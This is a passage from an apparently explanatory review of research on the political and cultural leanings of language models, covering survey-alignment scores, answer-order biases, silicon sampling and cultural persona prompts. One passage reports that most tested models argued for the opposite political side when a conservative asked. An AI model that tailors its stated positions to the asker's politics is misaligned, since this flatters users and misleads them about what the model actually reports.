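GPT-3.5 scored nearly at the center in French. The newer models scored on the libertarian left in every language, and most scored further in that direction outside English. Switching from English to Spanish or French also reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, depending on the language and the axis. Small shifts are enough to change the order, because all five economic scores in English lie within 1.4 points of one another. Still, a claim that one company's model is further left than another's may hold only in English.

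Poor translation alone could produce such differences, so the researchers had the translation program DeepL produce new Spanish and French versions from the English. Of the 13 shifts that had not depended on a handful of statements, 12 kept their direction and remained robust. Language also affected answers on the Swiss referenda, but mainly for some models. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of the proposals, while Mistral Large did so on only 50%.

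Not every test finds an effect of language. Levy Yeyati and colleagues report that Weeber and colleagues gave six models 239 statements from voting advice applications in five European languages and found very few significant differences between languages. Those six were the only models out of 15 that had passed a check for robust answers. Removing the unstable models first probably also reduces the variation found between languages.

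### A lean without a fixed position

Newer models still lean left, at least when they answer questionnaires for someone who hasn't mentioned their politics. The lean appears on the PCT, in Pew's survey questions and on Smartvote. On the PCT, the way answers are scored means that a model giving the same answer to every question wouldn't produce this result. This evidence leaves out models that refuse to answer. For example, Barmettler excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro from the 66 models because it declined 84% of the Smartvote questions.

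The size of the lean depends on which questions are counted. In their default answers, the six models Törnberg and Schimmel tested were closer to the Democrats on 57–63% of all the panel questions, but on 75–82% of the 293 questions where the two parties' supporters are furthest apart. A researcher could therefore use the same answers to report a strong or a weak lean.

These results count most against the claim that a model has a fixed position. Five of the six models argued for the other side on the PCT when a conservative asked. People also soften their opinions in front of those who disagree, which doesn't mean they have none, but they rarely argue for the other side. Ceron and colleagues' tests vary the statement and the instruction but never the asker, so a model could pass all of them and still change sides for a Republican. Its default score would then be a reasonable guide to what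 it tells users who haven't mentioned their politics, but a poor guide to what it tells those who have.

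## Whose survey answers do language models resemble?

A political quiz places a model on a scale, while opinion polls let researchers compare it with specific groups of people, because pollsters record how people of different ages, incomes and religions answered each question. Researchers can give a model the same questions and calculate its survey alignment, which measures how close the model's distribution of answers is to that of a human group.

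Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) made the best-known claim of this kind in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 surveys that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between 2017 and 2021, on subjects including guns, abortion, robots and family life. They compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 overlapping groups of Americans, such as Democrats, widowed people and people with incomes below $30,000.

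The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback, meaning answers that people had written or rated, shifted towards the views of liberal, well-educated and wealthy people. Santurkar and colleagues also reported that every model reflected the views of some groups poorly, including people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons.

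### How the alignment score works

The researchers gave each question to a model separately, with the options lettered in the order Pew had used. They recorded the probability of each letter as the first token of the response, left out the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. If A to D had probabilities of 0.12, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.03 (invented numbers), the model's distribution of opinions would be 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The letters received at least 30% of the probability on average, so in some models much of the probability may have gone to text that wasn't an answer.

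To compare this distribution with a group's, they used the Wasserstein distance, as Törnberg and Schimmel later did. For a question with $N$ ordered options, the largest possible distance is $N-1$ steps. The alignment between a model and a group over a set of questions $Q$ is

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{W(D_{\text{model}}(q),\, D_{\text{group}}(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $D$ stands for a distribution of answers and $W$ for the distance between two of them. A score of 1 means that the distributions are identical on every question.

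The table gives some of the published scores for two base models, ada and davinci, and for text-davinci-003, which Motoki and colleagues also tested. The last column comes from a check in which Santurkar and colleagues randomized the order of each question's options.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003, options shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.639 |
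| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.687 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.708 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.703 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.674 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.692 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.684 | 0.664 |
| Postgraduate education | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.716 | 0.703 |

The differences between groups are small, mostly a few hundredths of a point. Differences between models are larger, and they change what the "shift towards liberals" means. Very liberal people have a score of 0.768 with davinci and 0.711 with text-davinci-003, so the model trained on human feedback is further from them than the base model is. It is further from everyone, and the gap grew least for liberals and the highly educated. (The comparison is not an exact before and after, because text-davinci-003 did not start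 from davinci.)

When the answer options were shuffled, ada, the smallest of the nine models with 350 million parameters, had the highest alignment with the American public, at 0.814. It would be surprising if a model that small had learned the most about what Americans think.

Santurkar and colleagues suggested that the base models resembled one another because they had learned from similar internet text. They noted that the OpenAI models trained on feedback answered most like groups that matched the workers OpenAI had hired to give it, who were mostly young and had college degrees. They did not claim that the results reflected those workers' opinions, since nobody outside OpenAI knew who had worked on the commercial models.

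### Models filling in a census form

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, used the same method on a different questionnaire. They chose 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, on topics such as sex, age, income, health insurance and military service. They compared the models' answers with those of about 3.2 million people. They tested 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters, including GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4 and, in a later version of the paper, Llama 3.

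They first looked at entropy, a measure of how evenly answers are spread over the options, scaled from 0, when every answer is the same, to 1, when all options are equally likely. Americans' answers to the question about sex have an entropy near 1, because about half the population is female. Their answers to whether a person has given birth in the past 12 months have a much lower entropy, because most people answer no. A base model's entropy hardly depended on the question. It depended mostly on the model's size, with larger models giving more even answers.

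This suggested that the models were responding to something other than the content. The researchers therefore asked each question with the options in every possible order, or in a large sample of orders when there were too many, and measured A-bias. For a model $m$ and a question $q$ with $k_q$ options, it is

$$\text{A-bias} = P(\bar O_q^m = \text{"A"}) - \frac{1}{k_q}$$

where $\bar O_q^m$ is the letter the model chooses, averaged over the orders. Each option appears under "A" equally often, so a model that responds only to content chooses "A" with probability $1/k_q$ and has a bias of zero. On a two-option question, a model that chooses "A" 80% of the time has an A-bias of 0.3.

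Every model had a substantial bias toward the option labeled "A". The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, some of which chose "A" almost every time. Training models to follow instructions made little difference. Reversing the two options in the question about sex made GPT-2 appear to represent a mostly female population instead of a mostly male one.

In a further test on five families of open models, the researchers varied the answers' letters and positions separately. The letter usually had the larger effect, particularly in small models. The researchers suspected that models favour "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models preferred "I". With letters that rarely stand alone, such as R, S and N, the preference for a letter weakened somewhat but the preference for a position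 grew, so changing the labels doesn't remove the problem.

### Almost even answers

To correct for these preferences, the researchers averaged each model's responses over the different answer orders to get its adjusted response. Suppose a model chooses "A" with probability 0.8, whichever answer is labeled "A". It answers "male" 80% of the time when "male" is listed first and 20% of the time when "female" is listed first, so its adjusted response is 50% male and 50% female.

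After this adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every census question, whatever their size. Entropy varied more from question to question in models trained to follow instructions, but this training clearly brought answers closer to the census only in the largest models. GPT-4 resembled the population most, but its answers were closer to the census than to a perfectly even spread on only 6 of the 25 questions.

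Averaging a model's answers over different orders of the options tends to make them more even. The entropy of the averaged response can't be lower than the average entropy across the separate orders, and it is usually higher. But averaging doesn't change the answers of a model that responds the same way in every order, so it can't produce even answers on its own. If a model's averaged answers are even, either they were already even in each order or they followed the options' letters and positions. In both cases, they are little evidence of the model's view of the question.

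A more serious objection is that many census questions don't apply to a language model, which has no sex, income or health insurance, so spreading its probability evenly over the options could be a reasonable way to answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tried to make the task clearer with eight variations of the prompt, including one that asked the model to answer as if it lived in an American household. The results stayed much the same, but the researchers tried these variations only on models with public weights, which excludes GPT-4.

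The researchers also had models fill in the whole form one question at a time, with their earlier answers left in the prompt. A standard classifier could tell the generated forms from real ones with more than 90% accuracy for every model. To produce realistic forms, a model would also have to reproduce the correlations between people's answers. For example, few children are veterans, and few people without a job commute to work.

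The study also repeated the experiment on the Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had used. This is its most relevant test, because the objection about the census doesn't apply to opinion polls. Again, the answers of every model tested were closer to an even spread across the options than to the answers of any of the 60 groups.

### Why even answers look like agreement

A model that spreads its answers evenly will seem to resemble some groups more than others. To compare distributions on the census, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a share $p$ of a group answers yes to a yes-or-no question and the model answers 50/50. The divergence between them is

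$$\tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{p} + \tfrac12 \ln\frac{0.5}{1-p} = -\tfrac12 \ln\big(4p(1-p)\big)$$

For a group split 55/45, this is about 0.005 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. For a group split 90/10, it is about 0.51, a hundred times as much. The model therefore appears to represent the more evenly divided group much better, even though it has expressed no opinion.

The formula gives the same divergence for $p$ and $1-p$, so it measures only how divided a group is. A group in which 90% say yes is as far from the model as a group in which 90% say no.

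The same thing happens with the Wasserstein distance. On a question with two options, the alignment of a 50/50 model with a group is $1 - |p - 0.5|$. The table compares this model with one that always says yes.

| Share of the group that says yes | Alignment with a model that answers 50/50 | Alignment with a model that always says yes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 55% | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.10 |

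The second model's alignment depends on which side the group takes, as it should. But when the group's majority is smaller than 75%, as it often is, a model that always picks the majority's answer scores worse than one that shows no preference between the answers. This may be why ada scored higher than much larger models. Text-davinci-003 typically gave one option a probability above 0.99, and such answers score badly when a group is divided. For example, it expressed more than 99% approval of Joe Biden.

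Santurkar and colleagues noticed this problem and made a second comparison, in which they sharpened each group's answers until nearly all the weight fell on the most common one. In that comparison, text-davinci-003 closely matched liberals and moderates, and they described its answers as close to a caricature of those groups. However, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which still uses the same Pew questions, warns that majority answers can make two groups look more different than their full distributions do.

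### Which of the original findings this explains

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that a model's alignment with a group rose with the entropy of the group's answers, or how evenly they were spread across the options, on both the census and the Pew questions. They also checked the groups that Santurkar and colleagues had named. The groups that the base models seemed to represent best gave the most even answers in their categories. These were people with low incomes, political moderates, and Protestants and Catholics. Two of the groups that the models seemed to represent worst were people aged 65 and over, who gave the least even answers of any age group, and widowed people, who gave the least even answers of any marital status.

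This explains the base models' results better than the idea that they absorbed the opinions of people who write on the internet. All four base models' scores show a closer resemblance to people who didn't finish high school than to people with postgraduate degrees, which would be an odd effect of learning from the internet. The explanation also accounts for why the groups ranked so similarly for base models from two companies.

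The finding about older people was weak in text-davinci-003 even with the options in Pew's order. The model's alignment was 0.698 for people aged 65 and over and between 0.696 and 0.702 for the other age groups. This fits the explanation too, because a model that gives nearly all its probability to one option shouldn't favour divided groups.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift towards liberals could be an artifact of the models' preferences for letters and positions. But they didn't repeat the Pew survey on OpenAI's models because it would have cost too much. Santurkar and colleagues' claim about human feedback is based on those models.

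A check in the earlier study is evidence against the suggestion. With the options shuffled, text-davinci-003's alignment was 0.708 for liberals and 0.639 for very conservative people, a slightly larger gap than with Pew's order. If the model had always chosen "A", it would have picked each side of two-option questions about half the time, and its average alignment on them would have been 0.5 with every group. On longer scales, it would have seemed closer to groups that avoid the extreme options, which should favour moderates over liberals, if any group. The shuffled scores are therefore hard to explain unless the model responded to the content of the questions.

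That check used only one random order per question, so the result for any single question could be due to chance. Most of that chance variation should cancel out over 1,498 questions. However, all nine models saw the same random order for each question, so similar results from several models don't count as independent confirmation.

Three models in the later study, Llama 2 70B Chat and the two Llama 3 Instruct models, were also exceptions on the Pew questions. Before adjustment, their alignment was not correlated with the groups' entropy. They had used more computing power in their initial training than the other models tested on these questions, so they are probably the most similar to today's chatbots. After adjustment, Llama 2 70B Chat followed the same pattern as the others. The paper is less clear about the two Llama 3 models.

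A model that returns to the pattern after adjustment may still lean one way. In an invented example, 90% of liberals and 40% of conservatives choose the liberal answer to a question, and a model's adjusted response is 55% liberal. The model leans towards the liberal answer, but its alignment is 0.65 with liberals and 0.85 with conservatives, because conservatives are more evenly divided. One could correct for this by subtracting the alignment each group would have with a 50/50 model, which is 0.60 for liberals and 0.90 for conservatives. The results, +0.05 for liberals and −0.05 for conservatives, correctly show the liberal lean.

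The later paper is not entirely consistent about how much its finding explains. Its conclusion describes alignment as a proxy for the groups' entropy "for all models and surveys considered", but its section on the Pew questions says the finding "partially explains" some earlier results, which fits the evidence better.

Santurkar and colleagues had also qualified their claim. For each of the nine models, they calculated the share of topics on which the group it resembled most was also the group it resembled most overall. This share ranged from 39% to 62%. Text-davinci-003, for instance, leaned towards liberals on average but was closest to conservatives on religion. Similarly, the models that Ceron and colleagues tested were left-wing on most subjects but not on law and order.

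### The same question about nations

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison to countries. They asked one model made by Anthropic, where they worked, 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between two distributions of answers, which doesn't take into account the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make its answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages.

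Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated this test with other models on about 2,300 of the questions. The models' answers seemed closest to those of countries whose people were most divided, but all were closer to an even spread than to any country's answers. So a ranking of countries can arise the same way the ranking of American groups did.

However, the Anthropic model was not among those they tested, and on some questions its answers were far from even. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. Among people, 41% chose the economy in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia. The model is closest to the Americans on this question because it strongly favoured democracy. An average over all the questions could mix clear preferences like this one with the effect of even answers, and the published map of countries doesn't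 separate the two. The researchers also varied the amount of training on human feedback and were surprised that it had no strong effect on which countries the model resembled.

### Do models share people's response biases?

Santurkar and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that people are also sensitive to the form of a question. Pew keeps graded options in their natural order, so the human answers already include any effect of that order. If models had the same response biases as people, it would be fair to compare the two with the options in the same order, and averaging over orders might make the comparison worse.

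Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models have these biases. Starting from Pew questions in Santurkar and colleagues' collection, they made changes that are known to affect people's answers:

- turning a neutral question into one that begins "Wouldn't you agree", which makes people more likely to agree
- asking whether something should be forbidden instead of whether it should be allowed
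- reversing the options, since people tend to prefer those at the top of a written list
- adding "don't know" to a scale that already has a middle option
- removing the middle option

They also introduced three kinds of typing error as a control, such as swapping two letters inside a word. They had 2,578 pairs of questions in total. They collected 50 answers to each question from nine models and tested whether the average change across all questions differed from zero. Seven of the models were versions of Llama 2: three base models, their three chat versions and a tuned version called Solar. The other two were versions of GPT-3.5.

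No model responded to all five alterations as people do, and typing errors significantly changed every model's answers. The base version of Llama 2 70B was the most like people, but typing errors still affected its answers in the question sets for three of the five biases. The chat versions of Llama 2, which had been trained on human feedback, reacted less than the base versions to the changes that affect people and usually reacted more to typing errors. Typing errors significantly affected both versions in 29 cases, and the effect was larger in the chat version in 23 of them.

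People with firm opinions are less affected by how a question is asked. Tjuatja and colleagues looked for the same pattern in language models by comparing the entropy of a model's answers with how much those answers changed when the question was asked differently. They found no relationship in seven of the nine models and a weak one in the other two.

The study has no human answers to the altered questions, so it can compare only the direction of a change with earlier research, not its size. The control is also less certain, because the work cited as evidence that people are resistant to typing errors is about recognising words with jumbled letters, and someone who can read a jumbled question might still answer it differently. Even so, the results give little support to the idea that the models' biases and people's biases cancel out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also found that models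 favoured the letter "A" even when it wasn't at the top of the list, whereas people favour the top option.

Tjuatja and colleagues also calculated the nine models' alignment with the American public. The two versions of GPT-3.5 had almost the same alignment but reacted very differently to the altered questions. A good alignment score is therefore not evidence that a model answers surveys the way people do.

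### Models of 2025 and 2026

Santurkar and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. No one seems to have retested all of the disputed claims with newer models, though later evidence covers some of them.

Order effects persist, at least in small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) tested variants of Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, on World Values Survey questions with the answer scales reversed. The average answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study suggests that the model's small size may be one reason for the shift.

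Evenly spread answers may have become less typical of language models. *SocioBench* (2025) compared four models' answers with those of real respondents on a sample of questions about family and health. The models generally chose the popular options more often than people did, Llama-3.3-70B most of all, but Qwen3-32B tended to spread its answers more evenly.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) measures the distance between models' and people's answers to 100 Pew questions, as the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. On questions about values, the distance was 0.50 where people were divided and 0.43 where they mostly agreed. A model that spread its answers evenly across the options would show the opposite pattern. On factual questions, the distances were 0.42 and 0.48, as one would expect from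 evenly spread answers. These figures compare types of question, not groups of people, so they don't show which groups the models resemble.

If newer models concentrate their answers on fewer options, their alignment with a group should depend more on which side the group takes and less on how divided it is. The scores would then better measure a model's lean, but the model would still represent a population poorly. Models have improved in other respects, but this has not clearly brought their answers closer to the population's. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that GPT-6-sol, answering as a range of described people, was 31 percentage points from the population on average, compared with 30 for the much older GPT-4.1-mini.

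Törnberg and Schimmel came closest to testing the liberal shift in newer models. They found that, by default, all six of their models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on most of the Pew panel questions. They mostly collected a single written answer to each question, which can't be spread evenly across the options. A model that picked options at random would have been closer to each party about half the time, so evenly spread answers don't explain this lean.

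## Can a prompt make a model answer as a given nation or group would?

A model's default answers may not closely match those of any group, but a prompt can tell the model whom to imitate. If the imitation were good enough, a pollster could describe a thousand voters to the model and collect its answers without interviewing anyone. This method is popular. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites a review by Buskirk and colleagues in which 34% of the papers on language models and surveys used it.

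Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) named the method silicon sampling and provided its best-known evidence in *Out of One, Many*. They argued that GPT-3 has many biases rather than one, and that describing a person in the prompt brings out the biases typical of similar people.

### GPT-3 as a sample of American voters

The researchers wrote short first-person backstories for participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey. Each backstory included the participant's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics and church attendance. GPT-3 then continued a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers counted the answer as a Republican vote if the Republican candidate's probability was above 0.5.

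The backstories came from a representative survey because GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers are not representative. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, then

$$P(V) = \sum_B P(V \mid B)\,P(B)$$

The survey supplies $P(B)$, the mix of people in the population, and GPT-3 supplies $P(V \mid B)$, how each kind of person votes. The method can therefore correct a skewed mix of people, but not GPT-3's mistakes about how a particular kind of person votes.

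The totals were fairly close. GPT-3 gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012 (40.4% in the survey). It gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016 (47.7% in the survey) and 47.2% in 2020 (41.2% in the survey). The tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two yes-or-no measures are related, was between 0.90 and 0.94. The table shows how often GPT-3 matched the vote that a person reported.

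| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 85% | 87% | 89% |
| Strong partisans | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| Weak partisans | 74% | 74% | 82% |
| Independents | 59% | 62% | 53% |

GPT-3 did little better on independents than a coin toss, which would match 50% of the time. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. The backstories stated each person's party and ideology, so a simple rule that partisans vote for their own party would also have done well on everyone else. The result is good evidence that GPT-3 can tell how a conservative Republican votes, but weaker evidence that it can work out a person's politics from their age, race and income.

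In another test, people and GPT-3 each listed four words that describe Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought that 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists came from humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

The most demanding test checked whether GPT-3's answers were related to one another as people's were. The researchers gave GPT-3 a person's answers to 11 ANES questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (unrelated) to 1, to measure how strongly each pair of answers was related. The mean difference between the values for GPT-3 and for people was only −0.026.

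Positive and negative errors can cancel out in that average, and Cramér's V ignores the direction of a relation. Suppose 70% of men and 30% of women support a policy, but a model swaps the two percentages. Cramér's V is 0.4 in both cases, so the measure would show a perfect match. The voting test would have detected this reversal, but it covers only one kind of answer.

### Egyptians, Americans and the cultural map

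AlKhamissi, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) tried the same approach with national cultures in *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They selected 30 questions from the World Values Survey and 303 personas each from Egypt and the United States. Every Egyptian persona had an American counterpart of the same sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Four models answered each question as each persona, in English and in Arabic.

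The researchers compared each answer with that of the real person behind the persona. They used two scores, one that counted only exact matches and one that also gave partial credit for near misses on graded questions, so an answer one step away on a five-point scale earned 0.75. They left out questions that an Egyptian and their American counterpart had answered identically, because those can't show whether a model distinguishes the two cultures. The table shows the partial-credit scores.

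| Model | Egypt, in English | Egypt, in Arabic | US, in English | US, in Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (version 1106) | 47.1% | 50.2% | 66.0% | 63.8% |
| AceGPT-13B-Chat | 46.2% | 49.5% | 54.6% | 51.1% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 48.0% | 44.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |
| mT0-XXL | 45.2% | 46.7% | 53.2% | 57.8% |

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that all four models matched Americans better than Egyptians, whichever language they used. They also conclude that prompting in a country's main language improves the match. That holds for six of the eight combinations of model and country in their table, but for only five when only exact matches count. Changing the language moved the match by only 1.5 to 4.6 points in either direction, compared with an average gap of 12 points between the countries.

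These scores are hard to judge. If people's answers were spread evenly over five ordered options, a program that always chose the middle one would get a partial-credit score of 70% without any information about culture. Not all the survey questions are of that kind, so the 70% isn't directly comparable with the models' scores, but such a program would have been a useful baseline. Exact matches ranged from 23% to 40%. No model could reach 100%, since two Egyptians with the same description often disagree.

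Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, judged success by distance on a map of 112 countries and territories. The map has two axes, one from survival to self-expression values and one from traditional to secular values. They told GPT models to answer as people from each country, averaged the answers over ten versions of the prompt, and measured how far the model's point was from the country's. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, describe the results as mixed, because the instruction brought models closer to some countries but did not help, or increased the distance, for others.

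Averaging over ten prompts gives a steadier position than using one, but it doesn't show how far apart the ten positions were. A point on a map also represents only a country's average, so a model could match it exactly by giving the same moderate answer every time, even if the country's people were deeply divided.

### Right on average, wrong in the details

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) checked more than averages. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo answer 30 times as each of 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies (ANES), rating political and social groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). ChatGPT's average rating of every group was within one standard deviation of the human average, and its averages put the groups in nearly the same order as the human averages did.

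One standard deviation is a lenient test, because people's ratings vary widely. Errors also partly cancelled out in the averages. Among Democrats and Republicans separately, some of ChatGPT's ratings were off by 10 to 20 points. When answering as a Democrat, ChatGPT rated liberals higher and conservatives lower than real Democrats did, so a researcher relying on it would overestimate how hostile Americans are to one another.

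ChatGPT's ratings also varied too little, especially for racial and religious groups. Bisbee and colleagues show the consequences with a planned study. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the gap between partisans' ratings of their own side and the other side has grown since 2012. To have a 99% chance of detecting a change of size $\delta$ when individual gaps have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the researcher needs roughly

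$$n \approx (1.96 + 2.33)^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

people. In ChatGPT's data, the change is 12.5 points and the standard deviation 16.1, which gives about 30 people. (Bisbee and colleagues' own calculation gives 33.) In the real survey, the change is 7.8 and the standard deviation 31.4, which gives about 300. A researcher who planned the study with ChatGPT's data would recruit about a tenth of the people needed.

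The largest problems were in the relations between variables. The researchers ran 22 pairs of regressions to estimate how ratings change with one characteristic, such as age or education, with the others held constant. Of the coefficients from ChatGPT's data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So for about 15% of all coefficients, a researcher would have drawn the opposite of the correct conclusion, though some of these reversals may involve effects close to zero, where the sign matters little. The results were best for ideology and also good for party, although ChatGPT exaggerated party's influence.

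Prompts that described only a person's politics produced almost the same errors as full descriptions. Those that gave only age, gender, race, marital status, education and income produced much larger errors in ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, Muslims, and gays and lesbians. This strengthens the suspicion that GPT-3 predicted votes well mostly because the backstories included party and ideology.

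The results also depended on when the model was queried. Bisbee and colleagues ran a simpler version of their prompt in April, June and July 2023. The April and June ratings differed by no more than chance would explain. OpenAI updated the model on 25 June, and in July the same prompt produced noticeably milder ratings, with the coldest rising and the warmest falling. OpenAI kept the old version available only until September, after which nobody could repeat the original study exactly.

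Bisbee and colleagues used a different model, different questions and a different style of prompt from Argyle and colleagues, so they did not show that the voting results were wrong. ChatGPT had also been trained on human feedback, which may discourage harsh ratings of social groups. Bisbee and colleagues repeated parts of the study with GPT-4 and the open model Falcon-40B, and report that ChatGPT often did worse on other questions and in other countries than on the American thermometer ratings.

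The survey company Verasight later found a similar pattern in its own tests. Its first test, described in *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, was off by about 4 points on Trump's overall approval rating but by an average of more than 10 points within subgroups. In a fourth study, Verasight tried to build the best system it could. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, which Verasight published after that study, concludes that the method can recover overall opinion on a few prominent partisan questions but fails on almost everything else. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the conclusion agrees with the academic results.

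### When the format matters more than the country

Claims about a model's culture hold only if differences between countries are larger than those a change in the test can cause. Khan and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. They used 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered, each with four graded options. In this experiment, they did not ask the models to play anyone.

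In one comparison, they reversed the scale, so that 1 meant "Not at all important" instead of "Very important". In the other, they asked for the full text of the chosen option instead of its number. When answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, both changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

One step on a four-point scale is 0.33, so the benchmark is about a third of a step. For a model's plain average to move that far, about a third of its answers must, on balance, shift one step in the same direction. That is a lot of answers for a change that doesn't alter the question's meaning, and it means the choice of format alone can make a model's answers look like a different country's.

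### Choosing between cover letters

Khan and colleagues tested whether models have steadier preferences when they make decisions than when they answer questions about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite cover letters for technology jobs in contrasting styles, such as individualist and collectivist. The styles followed the six dimensions that the psychologist Geert Hofstede used to compare national cultures. Models then rated 600 pairs of letters, 100 for each dimension.

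The researchers varied whether the model compared two letters or rated each one alone, whether the scale had four, five or six points, whether the model gave reasons, and whether it played a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. They tested the effect of each of these four changes on six dimensions, and 14 of the 24 effects were statistically significant, compared with about one expected by chance. Changing the number of points on the scale affected five dimensions, and each of the other changes affected three.

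Some of these changes were less neutral than the study suggests. The hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", which could be a good reason to prefer a letter with a long-term outlook. The scales also differ in how they convert answers to numbers. "Very likely" becomes 1.0 on the four-point scale, where it is the top answer, but 0.8 on the six-point scale, where it is second from the top. Part of the shift between scales could therefore come from the conversion.

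The comparison between rating letters together and rating them separately doesn't have these flaws, and the results still differed between the two formats for three dimensions. Khan and colleagues note that people are also inconsistent in this way, but the inconsistency still means that a single format can't establish which culture's letters a model prefers.

### Do a few dimensions predict the rest?

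Researchers sometimes test a model on a few cultural dimensions and then describe its culture in general. Khan and colleagues tested this generalization with Hofstede's 24-question survey and 65 countries. They divided the countries among the five models, and each model answered as a typical person from each of its 13 countries. They then used a clustering program to group countries with similar scores on all six dimensions, and repeated this with every smaller set of dimensions.

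If a few dimensions predicted the rest, using only those few would produce roughly the same groups as using all of them. The researchers measured the agreement with the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 when two groupings agree only by chance and 1 when they are identical. With one or two dimensions, the index was close to chance. It rose above 0.8 once most of the dimensions were included, but some increase is inevitable because the smaller set then contains most of the information in the full set.

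The same thing happened with the human data. Two countries can be equally individualist and differ in most other ways, so the result is mainly a warning about Hofstede's dimensions, for people as much as for models. The dimension that did most to keep the groups together was indulgence for people and uncertainty avoidance for models. However, no two models played the same country, so this comparison mixes differences between countries with differences between the five models.

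### How far from real people?

Khan and colleagues also tested whether instructions could make the models answer the 180 questions as people from the 15 countries do. One prompt, adapted from AlKhamissi and colleagues, told the model to imagine being a person from the country and to convince readers that a typical person from there had chosen the answer. It left out age, class and the other details in the original personas. A program called DSPy produced the other prompt, using half the questions and their human answers to find good instructions and examples. The researchers tested that prompt on the other half.

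Khan and colleagues treated each set of answers as a list of numbers and calculated the distance between lists. They then divided the average distance between models and people by the average distance between people from different countries. A ratio of 1 would mean a model is as far from a country as other countries are. The ratio was 6.14 with the simple prompt and 1.94 with the optimised one. Even the best single model had ratios of 5.66 and 1.38. They conclude that people from another country are better stand-ins for a nation than a model told to imitate it.

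The smaller ratio may sound worse than it is. The human side of the comparison presumably consists of national averages, because the dataset records how each country's answers were distributed, not what each person chose. If the standard deviation between countries is 0.114, two countries typically differ by about $\sqrt{2} \times 0.114 = 0.16$ on a question. Individuals vary much more. If answers within a country have a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented but realistic figure), a resident's answer would typically be about 0.3 from the national average, which is about 1.9 times the difference between two countries. The models' ratio was 1.94, so the optimised prompt may have produced answers about as typical as one resident's. Even then, a model would be a poor substitute for a whole nation.

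The larger ratio, 6.14, is difficult to explain. A program that chose options at random would be about 0.4 from a national average on each question, for a ratio of roughly 2.5, so 6.14 would put the models much further from people than random answers are. This could happen if the models' answers and the human answers were coded differently, for example with some scales reversed. Until someone checks this, 6.14 is weak evidence of how badly the simple prompt works. Neither ratio shows whether the prompts helped, since that would require the same measurement for models without instructions.

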